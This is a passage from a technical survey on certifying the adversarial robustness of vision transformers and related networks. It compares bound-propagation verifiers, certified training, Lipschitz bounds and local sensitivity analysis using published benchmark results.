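Here $h_i^+$ is the vector of patch $i$ after attention and the residual connection, and $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_{ti}$ are fixed numbers and vectors that CROWN computes. Apart from a constant, this vector is

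$$h_i^+=h_i+\sum_h W_O^h\sum_j a_{ij}^h v_j^h,$$

where $h_i$ is the vector that entered the layer, $h$ as a superscript labels the attention head, and $W_O^h$ is the part of the trained output matrix that belongs to that head. Substituting this into the bound gives each attention weight $a_{ij}^h$ the coefficient

$$\gamma_{ti}\cdot W_O^h v_j^h(x).$$

In a one-layer model without normalisation, the value vectors are linear functions of the pixels, so the verifier can find the minimum of each coefficient with the formula CROWN uses for a linear function over a box. It bounds the part of the margin that bypasses attention in the same way. The rest of the procedure is the same as for attention alone. A digit model with 16 patches, four heads and ten classes needs 576 exact softmax solutions per image.

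For each rival class, the hybrid verifier keeps the higher of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN certificates. Suppose CROWN gives 0.4 and −0.2 for two rivals, and Vertex-CROWN gives −0.1 and 0.3. Neither method alone certifies the image, but the hybrid does, with certificates of 0.4 and 0.3. On digit models with a full block, direct CROWN took 0.11 seconds per image and the hybrid took 1.13.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the hybrid on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in ten classes, and on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained five networks for each setting and tested each network on the first 100 evaluation images, so each row of the table covers 500 tests. Width in the table is the length of each patch's vector. Every feed-forward block has 64 hidden neurons.

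| Images | Width, heads | Clean accuracy | ε | CROWN, share of all | Hybrid, share of all | Hybrid, share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clothing | 32, 4 | 70.8% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% | 67.6% |
| clothing | 32, 4 | 70.8% | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| clothing | 32, 4 | 70.8% | 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| clothing | 16, 2 | 67.2% | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% | 36.6% |
| photographs | 32, 4 | 34.6% | 0.005 | 12.6% | 15.0% | 39.9% |
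| photographs | 32, 4 | 34.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 6.9% |

The paper reports certified accuracy, which is the number of certificates divided by all 500 tests. The last column instead divides them by the number of correct answers, which was 358 for the wider clothing model, 344 for the narrower one and 188 for the photographs.

At the smallest radius for clothing, the exact softmax improved on direct CROWN's certificate for only 30.7% of the correctly classified images. At a radius of 0.02, it improved 99.7% of the certificates, by a median of 4.3. CROWN certified 28 of the 500 tests at that radius, while Vertex-CROWN alone and the hybrid of the two methods certified the same 70.

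At 0.03, the hybrid removed a great deal of slack, raising the average certificate from −38.2 to −4.6. But certified accuracy rose only from zero to 5.8%, because most of the certificates were still negative.

The narrower clothing model was 3.6 points less accurate than the wider one, but its certified accuracy at 0.02 was 25.2%, compared with 14.0% for the wider one. Model width may explain part of CROWN's difficulty, although the two models also differ in their number of heads and trained weights.

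The photograph models are poor classifiers, with 34.6% accuracy compared with 10% for guessing. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi call this a low-accuracy stress setting. The hybrid still tightens the bounds on photographs, but a user would have little reason to want a robustness proof for such a model. Removing the colours also reduces the input from 3,072 values to 1,024.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

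The bare attention models and the full blocks on clothing and photographs use different denominators. The two kinds of rate are related by

$$\text{certified accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times\text{certified share of correct images},$$

provided that all three refer to the same test images.

The share of correctly classified images that a verifier certifies can rise even as the model becomes less accurate. Suppose a model classifies only the ten easiest of 100 images correctly and the verifier certifies all ten. The certified share of correct images is 100%, but certified accuracy is 10%. If training lets the model also classify 50 harder images correctly, and the verifier certifies 20 of them along with the original ten, the certified share falls to 50% while certified accuracy rises to 30%.

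In the table above, certified accuracy is almost the same for photographs at 0.005 (15.0%) and for the wider clothing model at 0.02 (14.0%). However, the verifier certified 39.9% of the correctly classified photographs and 19.6% of the correctly classified clothing images. Certified accuracy is the more useful measure for a user who needs answers that are both correct and stable. The rate among correctly classified images may be better for studying how often a verifier succeeds when the model's answer is right.

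The choice can also reverse a ranking. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi ran the hybrid on ten-class digit models with a full block, again with 16 patches and a radius of 0.02. They reported the certified share of correctly classified images, using three training runs and 200 such images for each.

| Ten-class digit model, ε = 0.02 | Clean accuracy | CROWN, share of correct | New method, share of correct | New method, estimated share of all |
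|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention and linear classifier | 87.5% | 3.3% | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| full block | 74.9% | 10.2% | 14.3% | 10.7% |

The new method is Vertex-CROWN for the first model and the hybrid for the second. The last column multiplies the rate by clean accuracy, which assumes that the selected images are typical of all correctly classified images. The full block has a slightly higher rate among correctly classified images and a slightly lower rate among all images. Both differences are too small to matter with so few training runs, but they show that changing the denominator can change which model looks better.

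This pair of models also gives the closest comparison between bare attention and a full block. The exact softmax adds about 9.5 points on the bare model but only about 4 on the full block. A smaller gain is expected, because the linear bound on the feed-forward part already has slack before Vertex-Softmax receives its coefficients. However, direct CROWN certified three times as many images on the full block as on the bare model. Adding nonlinear steps can only add places where a relaxation loses information, so this result must come from the trained weights or the test images. One possible explanation is that the less accurate model was correct mainly on easy images.

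### Comparison with α-CROWN and branch and bound

According to the Vertex-Softmax paper's abstract, the method consistently matches or outperforms α-CROWN and branch and bound. Most of the evidence comes from small synthetic attention blocks, which do not classify images. The branch-and-bound baseline is the one in α,β-CROWN, limited to 600 seconds per problem.

| Tokens, length | ε | CROWN | α-CROWN | Vertex-CROWN | Branch and bound |
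|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 16 | 0.03 | – | 74.2% | 74.2% | – |
| 4, 16 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 4, 32 | 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| 6, 16 | 0.03 | – | 58.3% | 59.1% | – |

The two rows with branch and bound cover 24 problems each. Vertex-CROWN certified 15 problems in the first row and 12 in the second, while branch and bound certified 12 and 7. These differences are weak evidence about how often either method would succeed elsewhere. The comparison with α-CROWN is a little stronger because the certificates can be compared problem by problem. Vertex-CROWN gave the higher certificate on 21 of the 24 problems in the first row and 23 in the second.

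The methods differ much more clearly in running time. In these two tests, Vertex-CROWN took less than 0.04 seconds per problem, α-CROWN took about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds, and branch and bound averaged 268 and 395 seconds.

Branch and bound left 10 problems undecided in the first test and 15 in the second, and two more in each test ended in an error or ran out of memory. The average times suggest that successful proofs usually finished within about a minute and that the undecided problems ran to the time limit. If so, a somewhat longer limit might not have helped much.

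The comparison on images is less favourable to Vertex-CROWN. The model, described in the section on information loss, has several heads, a residual connection and a clean accuracy of 99.8%. α-CROWN certified more images than Vertex-CROWN at the smaller radius but fewer at the larger one, so the word "consistently" is too strong. Vertex-CROWN still got similar results in about a fiftieth of the time, taking about 0.07 seconds per image compared with about 3.7 for α-CROWN.

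The paper gives no branch-and-bound results for its image models, but GenBaB's results on one-layer vision transformers suggest that branching could improve considerably on the paper's results. GenBaB certified most of the difficult images at a radius of 1/255, mainly by splitting ReLUs in the feed-forward block, which a bare attention layer lacks.

A verifier could also combine the two methods by running Vertex-Softmax on the smaller score boxes after each split and keeping the higher of the Vertex-Softmax certificate and the usual one. Each case's certificate would be at least as high as before, but each case would take longer, so the verifier could examine fewer of them within the time limit.

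## How the gap between certified and true robustness changes with model size

The vision transformers in verification research are much smaller than those in ordinary use, so it matters whether the gap between certified and true robustness widens as models grow. A model can grow in its number of patches, embedding dimension, heads, layers or input pixels. Each affects the bounds differently, and how much it matters depends on the perturbation radius.

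On a single image, the gap is the slack in the certificate. This slack means little unless we compare it with the margins, because multiplying the classifier's final matrix by ten multiplies every margin and all the slack by ten without changing any prediction or certification result. Over a test set, the gap is true robust accuracy minus certified accuracy.

Since true robust accuracy is unknown, researchers usually estimate the gap by subtracting certified accuracy from accuracy under attack. That difference is only an upper limit on the gap, and the limit can rise while the gap stays the same. The verifier left more than twice as many test images undecided on the wider of the two convolutional networks in the first section, but the gap would be zero for both if all the undecided images were fragile. Proving that a verifier's gap has at least a certain size requires certifying images that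 it missed.

### A larger network that computes the same function

Adding neurons can weaken a certificate without changing the classifier's robustness at all. Suppose a value $z$ between 1 and 3 enters a ReLU. The ReLU passes it on unchanged, so the verifier needs no relaxation. The same value can also be written as

$$z = 2+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-z).$$

This version uses two neurons instead of one, and both are unstable because their inputs range from −1 to 1. At $z=2$ both neurons output 0, but the triangle relaxation allows each to output up to 0.5. The relaxed result can therefore be between 1.5 and 2.5.

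*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark called Relusplitter that exploits this effect. Its designers make stable neurons unstable to produce networks that compute the same function as the originals but are harder to verify. Any growth in the gap is then due entirely to the verification method. Comparing trained networks of different sizes mixes changes in slack with changes in true robustness, because those networks compute different functions.

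### More patches

A longer attention row doesn't necessarily make the score box looser. Suppose every score in a row ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and half the patches have coefficient −1 and the other half 1. The exact minimum over the score box is $-\tanh(0.5)\approx-0.46$, whether the row has two patches or two hundred.

The amount of the box that the network reaches can change with row length. In a row of two patches, if the one with coefficient −1 has score $t$ and the other has score $-t$, the row's contribution reaches −0.46 at $t=0.5$, so the bound is exact. If the row also has a patch with coefficient −1 and score $-t$, and another with coefficient 1 and score $t$, the four contributions cancel for every $t$. The true minimum is then 0, while the bound is still −0.46. The slack therefore rises from 0 to 0.46 as the row grows from two patches to four, and adding further copies of these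 four patches leaves it unchanged.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found a similar pattern in their synthetic attention problems. They generated 600 problems for each row length, with a perturbation radius of 0.02. The attacked margin in the table is the sum of the average certificate and the average gap.

| Tokens | Certified | Average margin under the best attack | Average certificate | Gap, Vertex-Softmax | Gap, log-sum-exp bounds |
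|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.0% | 0.254 | −0.202 | 0.456 | 0.525 |
| 8 | 5.3% | 0.161 | −0.337 | 0.497 | 0.589 |
| 16 | 0.7% | 0.093 | −0.428 | 0.521 | 0.632 |
| 32 | 0.0% | 0.066 | −0.466 | 0.532 | 0.653 |
| 64 | 0.0% | 0.031 | −0.509 | 0.541 | 0.671 |
| 128 | 0.0% | 0.011 | −0.532 | 0.543 | 0.677 |

Going from 4 to 8 tokens added 0.041 to the gap for Vertex-Softmax, while going from 64 to 128 added only 0.002. However, the gap grew from 1.8 to about 50 times the attacked margin, almost entirely because the margin shrank. The margins may have shrunk because attention averages its values, and an average of many unrelated values tends towards zero. Training could prevent this in a real classifier by making it attend to the informative patches.

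The choice of softmax bound mattered more in longer rows. Solving the softmax exactly removed 13% of the log-sum-exp method's gap in rows of 4 tokens and 20% in rows of 128.

In trained models, using more patches also makes each patch smaller. This may be part of the reason the digit models with 49 patches had higher certified rates than those with 16. If a patch has $n$ pixels and the embedding weights have a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$, a perturbation can move each entry of the embedding by about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. That is $7\varepsilon$ for a patch of 7 by 7 pixels and $4\varepsilon$ for one of 4 by 4. The gap around a product of two such entries would then be about a third as large with the smaller patches.

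### Wider vectors and more heads

Longer queries and keys loosen the bounds on attention scores, because each score sums more products.

The experiments agree with this, although most do not include accuracy under attack. In the synthetic blocks with four tokens, doubling the vector length cut the share certified at a radius of 0.03 by two thirds for α-CROWN and by one third for Vertex-CROWN. Wei and colleagues' largest digit classifier had much lower certified accuracy than their smallest, even though it was more accurate on unaltered images. The larger networks may have been less robust, harder to certify, or both.

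The two convolutional networks provide better evidence, because the same verifier ran on the full test set for each. The bound on the gap was more than twice as large for the wider network, which showed no sign of being more fragile. However, both are feed-forward networks, and there is only one of each width.

More attention heads give the verifier more softmax steps to relax, but GenBaB's results show no consistent effect on its success rate. Increasing the heads from three to six raised the rate from 73% to 78% on one-layer vision transformers and lowered it from 90% to 81% on two-layer ones.

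### More layers

Depth can turn a small relative error into a large one. Suppose each layer exactly doubles the half-width $h$ of its input interval, and the relaxation adds $h^2$, as it might for a product. If $h$ starts at 0.01, the bound is 0.5% too wide after one layer and 3.6% after three. If $h$ starts at 0.1, those errors are 5% and 43%. The true interval also becomes eight times as wide over three layers, so a deeper network of this kind would be less robust as well as harder to certify.

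Huang and colleagues measured certified radii on sentiment classifiers of different depths. The table gives the best average radius from their methods when the perturbation is limited separately in each coordinate of one word's embedding.

| Layers | Yelp accuracy | Yelp certified radius | SST accuracy | SST certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.84% | 0.0275 | 83.94% | 0.0348 |
| 2 | 91.89% | 0.0173 | 84.06% | 0.0249 |
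| 3 | 92.02% | 0.0112 | 84.61% | 0.0210 |

With three layers instead of one, the certified radius was 59% smaller on Yelp and 40% smaller on SST, while accuracy barely changed. For perturbations limited by Euclidean length or by the sum of absolute changes, it was 40% to 56% smaller. But Huang and colleagues did not search for the smallest successful perturbation, so these results don't show how the gap between certified and true radius changed. If the true radius fell by the same proportion, the ratio between the two stayed constant and the absolute gap shrank.

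In their 2020 experiments, Shi and colleagues searched for the nearest word that changed the classifier's answer. The certified radius fell from 27% of the distance to that word with one layer to 3% with three. The distance rose slightly, so the search gave no sign that the deeper classifiers were more fragile. This is the most direct evidence that the gap grows with depth. However, the search considered only real words, and a less restricted attack might have found more of the closer failures on the deeper models.

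Better bounding planes for the products would probably not change the result much, since tuning the planes enlarged the certified radii only slightly in Huang and colleagues' tests.

### Text-recognition transformers with four to six layers

The largest vision transformers discussed so far have three layers. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) certified deeper ones that read words in photographs, such as those on street signs. Its main model has five layers and about 700,000 parameters. It takes a greyscale image of 20 by 100 pixels, cuts it into 80 patches and represents each patch as a vector of length 128.

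The model outputs a sequence of characters, and a certificate has to cover the whole word. At each position, the model chooses among 42 labels, one of which marks the end of the word. A six-letter word therefore involves seven labels with 41 alternatives each, or 287 margins, compared with nine for a CIFAR-10 image.

Shao and colleagues used linear bounds equivalent to CROWN's, with the log-sum-exp bounds for the softmax. Attention weights sum to one, so they added a step in which the verifier replaces the weight that has the widest interval with one minus the sum of the others. This expression is an exact linear function of the other weights, so later layers can cancel parts of it. The step never lowered the certified share in their tests. Their normalisation only subtracts the mean, which avoids the difficult division.

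The models were trained on adversarial examples and tested on the first 200 correctly classified images from each of six collections. The table shows the certified share of these images, averaged over the collections.

| Layers | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.1% | 72.2% | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 25.8% |
| 6 | 92.5% | 61.1% | 43.3% | 18.1% |

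Much smaller models are usually tested at a radius of 1/255, or about 0.0039, which lies between the second and third columns. A single relaxation can therefore certify more than half of the images that a five-layer transformer classifies correctly at about that radius.

Shao and colleagues attribute the six-layer model's lower certification rates to errors that compound with depth. The effect of the radius is consistent with that explanation, since the six-layer model had 5% fewer certificates than the four-layer model at the smallest radius and 33% fewer at the largest. However, a less robust model could produce the same pattern, and the paper does not report accuracy under attack for these models. Adding the fifth layer also lowered the certification rate by only about one percentage point at each radius, while adding the sixth lowered it by between 4 and 12. Steadily accumulating slack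 would not obviously produce such a jump, so differences between the trained models may have contributed.

The same study shows why parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a model is to certify. Two other text readers had about 500,000 parameters each and used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. At a radius of 0.005, their average certified shares were 39.5% and 29.3%, compared with 55.4% for the larger five-layer transformer. Each step in a recurrent network lengthens the chain of relaxed operations. The recurrent models' certified shares dropped sharply for words longer than nine characters, while the transformer's dropped less because it predicts all the characters in parallel.

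### More pixels and larger perturbations

Higher resolution can reduce true robustness without loosening the certificate. For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact, and the largest change in the margin is ε times the sum of the absolute pixel weights. With $n$ pixel values and weights of typical size $1/\sqrt n$, the largest change is about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32×32 image, so the same ε could change the margin about seven times as much.

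Nonlinear layers would add slack. A 16 by 16 patch of colour pixels has 768 values, and a 4 by 4 patch has 48. Under the same assumption about weights, the embedding intervals would be four times as wide for the larger patch, and the gap around a product of two entries would be 16 times as large. A model for large images could therefore start with much looser attention bounds even if its layers were no wider or deeper. Dividing ε by four would make the intervals as narrow as those for the smaller patch, but the certificate would then cover smaller changes.

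The number of inputs that can vary also determines how finely a verifier can split the problem. With five inputs, cutting each interval into four gives 1,024 smaller boxes, each with a gap around a product of two inputs that is a sixteenth of its original size. With 3,072 inputs, cutting each interval just once would give $2^{3072}$ boxes.

Results from the 2025 competition reflect this. The table shows how many verification tasks α,β-CROWN settled in five of the benchmarks.

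| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Residual networks, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

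The networks in the first row generate a road image from five numbers and then estimate the distance to a vehicle in it. Some include a vision transformer, and the verifier still settled all 21 tasks. VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, has more parameters than the smallest standard vision transformer. The VGG16 tasks range from perturbing a single pixel to perturbing all 150,528 input values, so some are far easier than verifying a full ε-box.

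The transformers have by far the fewest parameters in the table, yet the verifier left more of their tasks undecided than in any other row. Verification can therefore succeed on very large networks and be difficult on very small ones. The table doesn't measure the effect of attention, because each benchmark has its own perturbations and its own way of selecting tasks.

### The competition's vision transformers

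The α,β-CROWN team designed the two transformers in the last row, which differ in more than their number of layers.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 by 16 pixels | 8 by 8 pixels |
| Patches | 4 | 16 |
| Radius in adversarial training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Extra training term for tight interval bounds | no | yes, with weight 0.01 |
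| Accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The designers removed every test image that plain CROWN certified at a radius of 1/255. They also removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample at that radius, using 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each model and set a limit of 100 seconds per image.

α,β-CROWN certified 125 of the 200 images. PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes, certified 83, and NeuralSAT, which combines bound propagation with techniques from logical satisfiability solvers, certified 67. No tool found a counterexample. On the same two models, then, NeuralSAT missed at least 58 robust images, provided that α,β-CROWN's certificates are correct. At most 75 of the 200 images remain undecided, and possibly fewer, because the other tools may have certified some of those that α,β-CROWN missed.

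The published scores combine the two models. Even separate scores would not isolate the effect of a third layer, because the models also differ in other ways.

The filtering also leaves a test set with almost no known counterexamples, which, as Kaulen and colleagues note, may fail to expose an unsound verifier. A tool that labelled every image robust could get a perfect score. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report a soundness error that the α,β-CROWN team discovered on this benchmark. The competition version of the verifier Marabou passed the problem to the commercial optimiser Gurobi, which sometimes reported that no counterexample existed where the organisers expected one.

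### The distance to standard models

The text-recognition transformer of Shao and colleagues has about ten times as many parameters as the competition models, and the smallest standard vision transformer has more than 120 times as many as that. For images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, each row of its attention matrix has 197 entries, one for each of the 196 patches and one for the class token. Shao and colleagues trained their own small models because the pretrained versions were too large for their method.

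For a standard model without certificates, the gap could be as large as its full accuracy under attack. Extrapolating from models with one to six layers would be risky, because going from five layers to six had several times the effect of going from four to five. Other guarantees, such as those from randomized smoothing, can cover larger models but involve a different kind of proof or a modified classifier.

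Running time would also widen the gap in practice. Shao and colleagues needed an average of 14 seconds to bound one image with a single relaxation. A verifier that took 14 seconds per case and handled cases one at a time could examine about 21 within GenBaB's 300-second limit, enough to cover every combination of only four splits. Handling cases in parallel and reusing earlier bounds would help, but larger models leave less memory for parallel work. The gap after branching could therefore grow with model size even if a single relaxation became no looser.

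### Whether the gap really grows

GenBaB's results on four vision transformers appear to contradict the idea that depth widens the gap. The method left 38 of 159 images undecided on the one-layer models (24%) and 20 of 141 on the two-layer models (14%). All the images counted had survived PGD, so certified accuracy was closer to the PGD upper bound on the deeper models.

The results also bound the gap for a single relaxation, because branching proved the robustness of many images that α-CROWN alone could not certify. Of the images left after filtering, between 74% and 97% for the one-layer models and between 73% and 87% for the two-layer models are robust but not certified by α-CROWN. The two-layer range lies almost entirely within the one-layer range, so the results give no evidence that the gap grows from one layer to two.

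But the filter depends on the model, because it removes the images that plain CROWN can certify. If CROWN is looser on a deeper model, it leaves more of the easy images in the set, and a stronger method then certifies them. The higher success rate on the two-layer models could therefore be partly due to CROWN being looser on them. The results without branching are consistent with this, since α-CROWN certified 18 of the 141 images on the two-layer models and 4 of the 159 on the one-layer models.

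To compare the models over a full test set, we would have to multiply the undecided share by the share of images that the filter kept. If the filter kept 30% of all test images for the one-layer models and 60% for the two-layer ones, the undecided images would make up 7.2% and 8.5% of the test set, and the order would reverse. The 30% and 60% figures are invented, but they show that we cannot tell from the filtered rates alone which models leave more of the full test set undecided.

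Training also confounds comparisons between model sizes. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training considerably raised the share of images they could certify, but the best training strength depended on the architecture. For the transformer, it was about 0.025, and stronger training lowered accuracy without increasing the certified share. Using one training recipe for every size could therefore favour some sizes over others. Shao and colleagues also found that the certified share approached 100% among the model's most confident predictions. If a larger model is more confident, its larger margins may offset the additional slack.

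Attacks may also become less effective as models grow, which would make the gap look larger than it is. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all 50 tasks in the benchmark designed to defeat PGD, so a failed PGD attack is not strong evidence of robustness on such networks. It is unknown whether attacks miss more counterexamples in larger transformers with ordinary training.

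The gap probably grows with depth and width when the relaxation and radius are fixed. The bounds on products, the sentiment classifiers and the two convolutional networks all support this. The evidence for vision transformers is much weaker, and there is little reason to expect the gap to keep growing with the number of patches. A convincing test would train several models of each size, tune training separately for each size, and run the same strong attack and the same verifiers on an unfiltered test set.

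## Guarantees from training, Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing

The verifiers in the earlier sections compute tighter bounds for a network that is already trained. Another option is to train the network so that normally loose bounds become accurate. One can also limit how fast the network's output changes as the image changes, or replace the network with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the image. These approaches give different kinds of guarantee, and each lowers accuracy somewhat or adds computing time.

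### Training a network so that its bounds are tight

The example with two ReLUs shows how training can help. Give $y$ a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+wy)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-wy),\qquad -1\le x\le 1,\quad -1\le y\le 1.$$

The true maximum of $f$ is 2 for every such $w$. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU by $1+w$, so its upper bound on $f$ is $2+2w$. This bound is 4 when $w=1$, but for any $w$ below 0.25 it proves that $f$ stays below 2.5. Training can therefore tighten the bound by shrinking weights whose effects cancel, but $f$ then hardly responds to $y$.

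Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the margin is small or negative. With two classes and a margin $m$, the usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A robust network should have a low loss at the worst image in the ε-box, but computing that loss is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the image that an attack finds, which gives too low an estimate of the worst loss. Interval-bound training replaces the margin with its certified lower bound, which gives too high an estimate:

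$$L_{\text{attack}}\ \le\ L_{\text{worst}}\ \le\ L_{\text{interval}}.$$

If the attack reduces the margin to 0.6 and the certificate is −0.3, the two estimates are 0.44 and 0.85.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, simply mix them:

$$L_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

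They call this method MTL-IBP. A small $\alpha$ preserves accuracy but leaves the network hard to verify, while a large one makes it easier to verify but less accurate. An earlier method, SABR, strikes a similar balance by computing interval bounds over a small box around the adversarial example instead of the whole ε-box. De Palma and colleagues found that the best $\alpha$ is not necessarily the one that estimates the worst loss most closely. Tighter relaxations do not necessarily improve training, because they make the loss harder to minimise.

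Certified training makes a network much easier to verify, but a verifier still has to certify each image afterwards. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports results for digit classifiers trained in two ways, at a radius of 0.1. After adversarial training, 98.97% of test images were still classified correctly under attack, but a complete verifier certified none of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. After interval-bound training, 98.27% were classified correctly under attack and the verifier certified 98.26%. Ten images are too few to measure the first network's certified accuracy, but the difference in certification is still very large. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 98.87% after interval-bound training, compared with 99.47% after adversarial training.

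Accuracy falls much more on photographs. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tuned several methods on a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Of the settings the paper lists for each method, the table shows the one with the highest certified accuracy for interval bounds alone and for the mixture, and the one with the highest clean accuracy for SABR.

| ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
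|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | interval bounds alone | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | mixed with attacks (MTL-IBP) | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| 2/255 | small boxes around attacks (SABR) | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| 8/255 | interval bounds alone | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| 8/255 | mixed with attacks (MTL-IBP) | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| 8/255 | small boxes around attacks (SABR) | 56.06% | 34.26% |

At 2/255, adding attacks improved both clean and certified accuracy by more than eight points. At 8/255, it improved only clean accuracy, and certified accuracy has barely changed since the first interval-bound methods. At 2/255, the convolutional network from the 2026 competition, described in the first section, does slightly better on both measures than any of these.

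These networks also show that a small gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack does not imply good robustness. In *CTBENCH*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds alone reached 55.99% certified accuracy and 56.10% accuracy under attack at 2/255. The verifier could therefore have missed at most 0.11 points of robust accuracy, yet networks trained with the mixed methods have certified accuracy over eight points higher.

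The figures in the table are somewhat too high because the researchers followed the field's custom of tuning on the test set. When they tuned on separate images, the results at 2/255 were always worse. Verification is also slow. Checking the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change which settings performed best.

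Nearly all published results on certified training are for convolutional networks. The closest vision transformer example is the competition model trained with a small interval-bound term, but the competition results do not isolate that term's effect.

The width of the interval bounds is a likely obstacle. These bounds were nearly useless on three-layer sentiment classifiers, so the interval loss of an untrained transformer could be enormous. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes the same problem in a deeper network on CIFAR-10. With a small $\alpha$, the mixed loss collapsed to the adversarial loss, and with a larger $\alpha$, it exploded along with the interval bounds.

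Mixing the logarithms of the two losses worked better, reaching almost 20% certified accuracy at 8/255, where the ordinary mixture reached practically none. This may be because a very large interval loss dominates the ordinary mixture but has much less effect on the logarithmic one. If the attack loss is 1, the interval loss is a million and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the ordinary mixture is about 10,001, while the logarithmic mixture is only 1.15. The logarithmic mixture might suit transformers better, but that would need testing.

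### Limiting how fast the output can change

A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far a function's output can move for a given change in its input:

$$\|F(x')-F(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|.$$

Most of this work measures both changes by their Euclidean length, also called the ℓ2 distance, and certifies a ball of radius $r$ instead of an ε-box. If the list of class scores moves by a distance $D$, the margin can fall by at most $\sqrt2\,D$, which happens when the correct score drops and the rival's rises by equal amounts. The classifier's answer therefore holds within

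$$r=\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where the margin is the one against the closest rival on the unaltered image. A margin of 2 and a constant of 10 give $r=0.141$, or 36/255, a common test radius. Once $L$ is known, a certificate costs only one ordinary run of the network.

Finding a small enough $L$ is difficult. The standard bound, the product of the layers' constants, can be very loose. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 2. The product is 4, but the two layers together change nothing, so their true constant is 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes the usual remedy of building the network from layers that never increase distances. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length, so the product bound does not overestimate how much they stretch distances.

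### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

This remedy does not carry over directly to dot-product attention. Consider three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, $t$ and $-t$, and let the query, key and value of each token equal the token itself. All three scores for the first token are 0, so its attention weights are equal and its output is 0. If the first token rises by a small amount $\delta$, it begins to favour the token $t$ over $-t$, and its output changes by approximately

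$$\frac{1+2t^2}{3}\,\delta.$$

The factor is 1 for $t=1$, 67 for $t=10$ and about 6,667 for $t=100$. Since $t$ can be as large as we like, no single constant covers all inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so an image classifier can still have a finite constant, but it may be too large to be useful.

The unbounded growth comes from multiplying queries by keys, the same step that made exact verification hard, and not from the softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that when the scores in a row change, the attention weights change by at most half as much, under any of the usual measures of distance. Measurements on three standard vision transformers with 86 to 632 million parameters agreed with this bound.

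### Local bounds with LoFAST

A certificate for one image needs only a bound that holds near that image, rather than a constant that holds everywhere. In *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) present LoFAST, a method that bounds how far the output can move from its value at a particular input.

For a single head with a residual connection, write the layer as $F(H)=H+P(H)HW$. The rows of $H$ are the tokens, $P(H)$ contains the attention weights, and $W$ is the product of the value and output matrices. If the tokens change by $\Gamma$, with total Euclidean length at most $r$, then

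$$F(H+\Gamma)-F(H)=\bigl[\Gamma+P(H)\Gamma W\bigr]+\bigl[P(H+\Gamma)-P(H)\bigr](H+\Gamma)W.$$

The first part keeps the attention weights at their original values. It is linear in $\Gamma$, so the largest singular value of a known matrix gives its exact worst case. Treating the residual connection and attention together also preserves any cancellation between them.

The second part comes from the change in the weights. LoFAST bounds it by the largest possible change in the scores times the largest possible size of the values. With $A=W_QW_K^\top$ and $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest singular value, this gives

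$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{d_k}}\bigl(\|AH^\top\|+\|HA\|+r\|A\|\bigr)\bigl(\|HW\|+r\|W\|\bigr).$$

The bound is small if the tokens and the weight matrices are small. Adding both parts bounds how far the layer's output can move, and this distance serves as the radius for the next layer. Looseness in one layer therefore carries over to every later layer.

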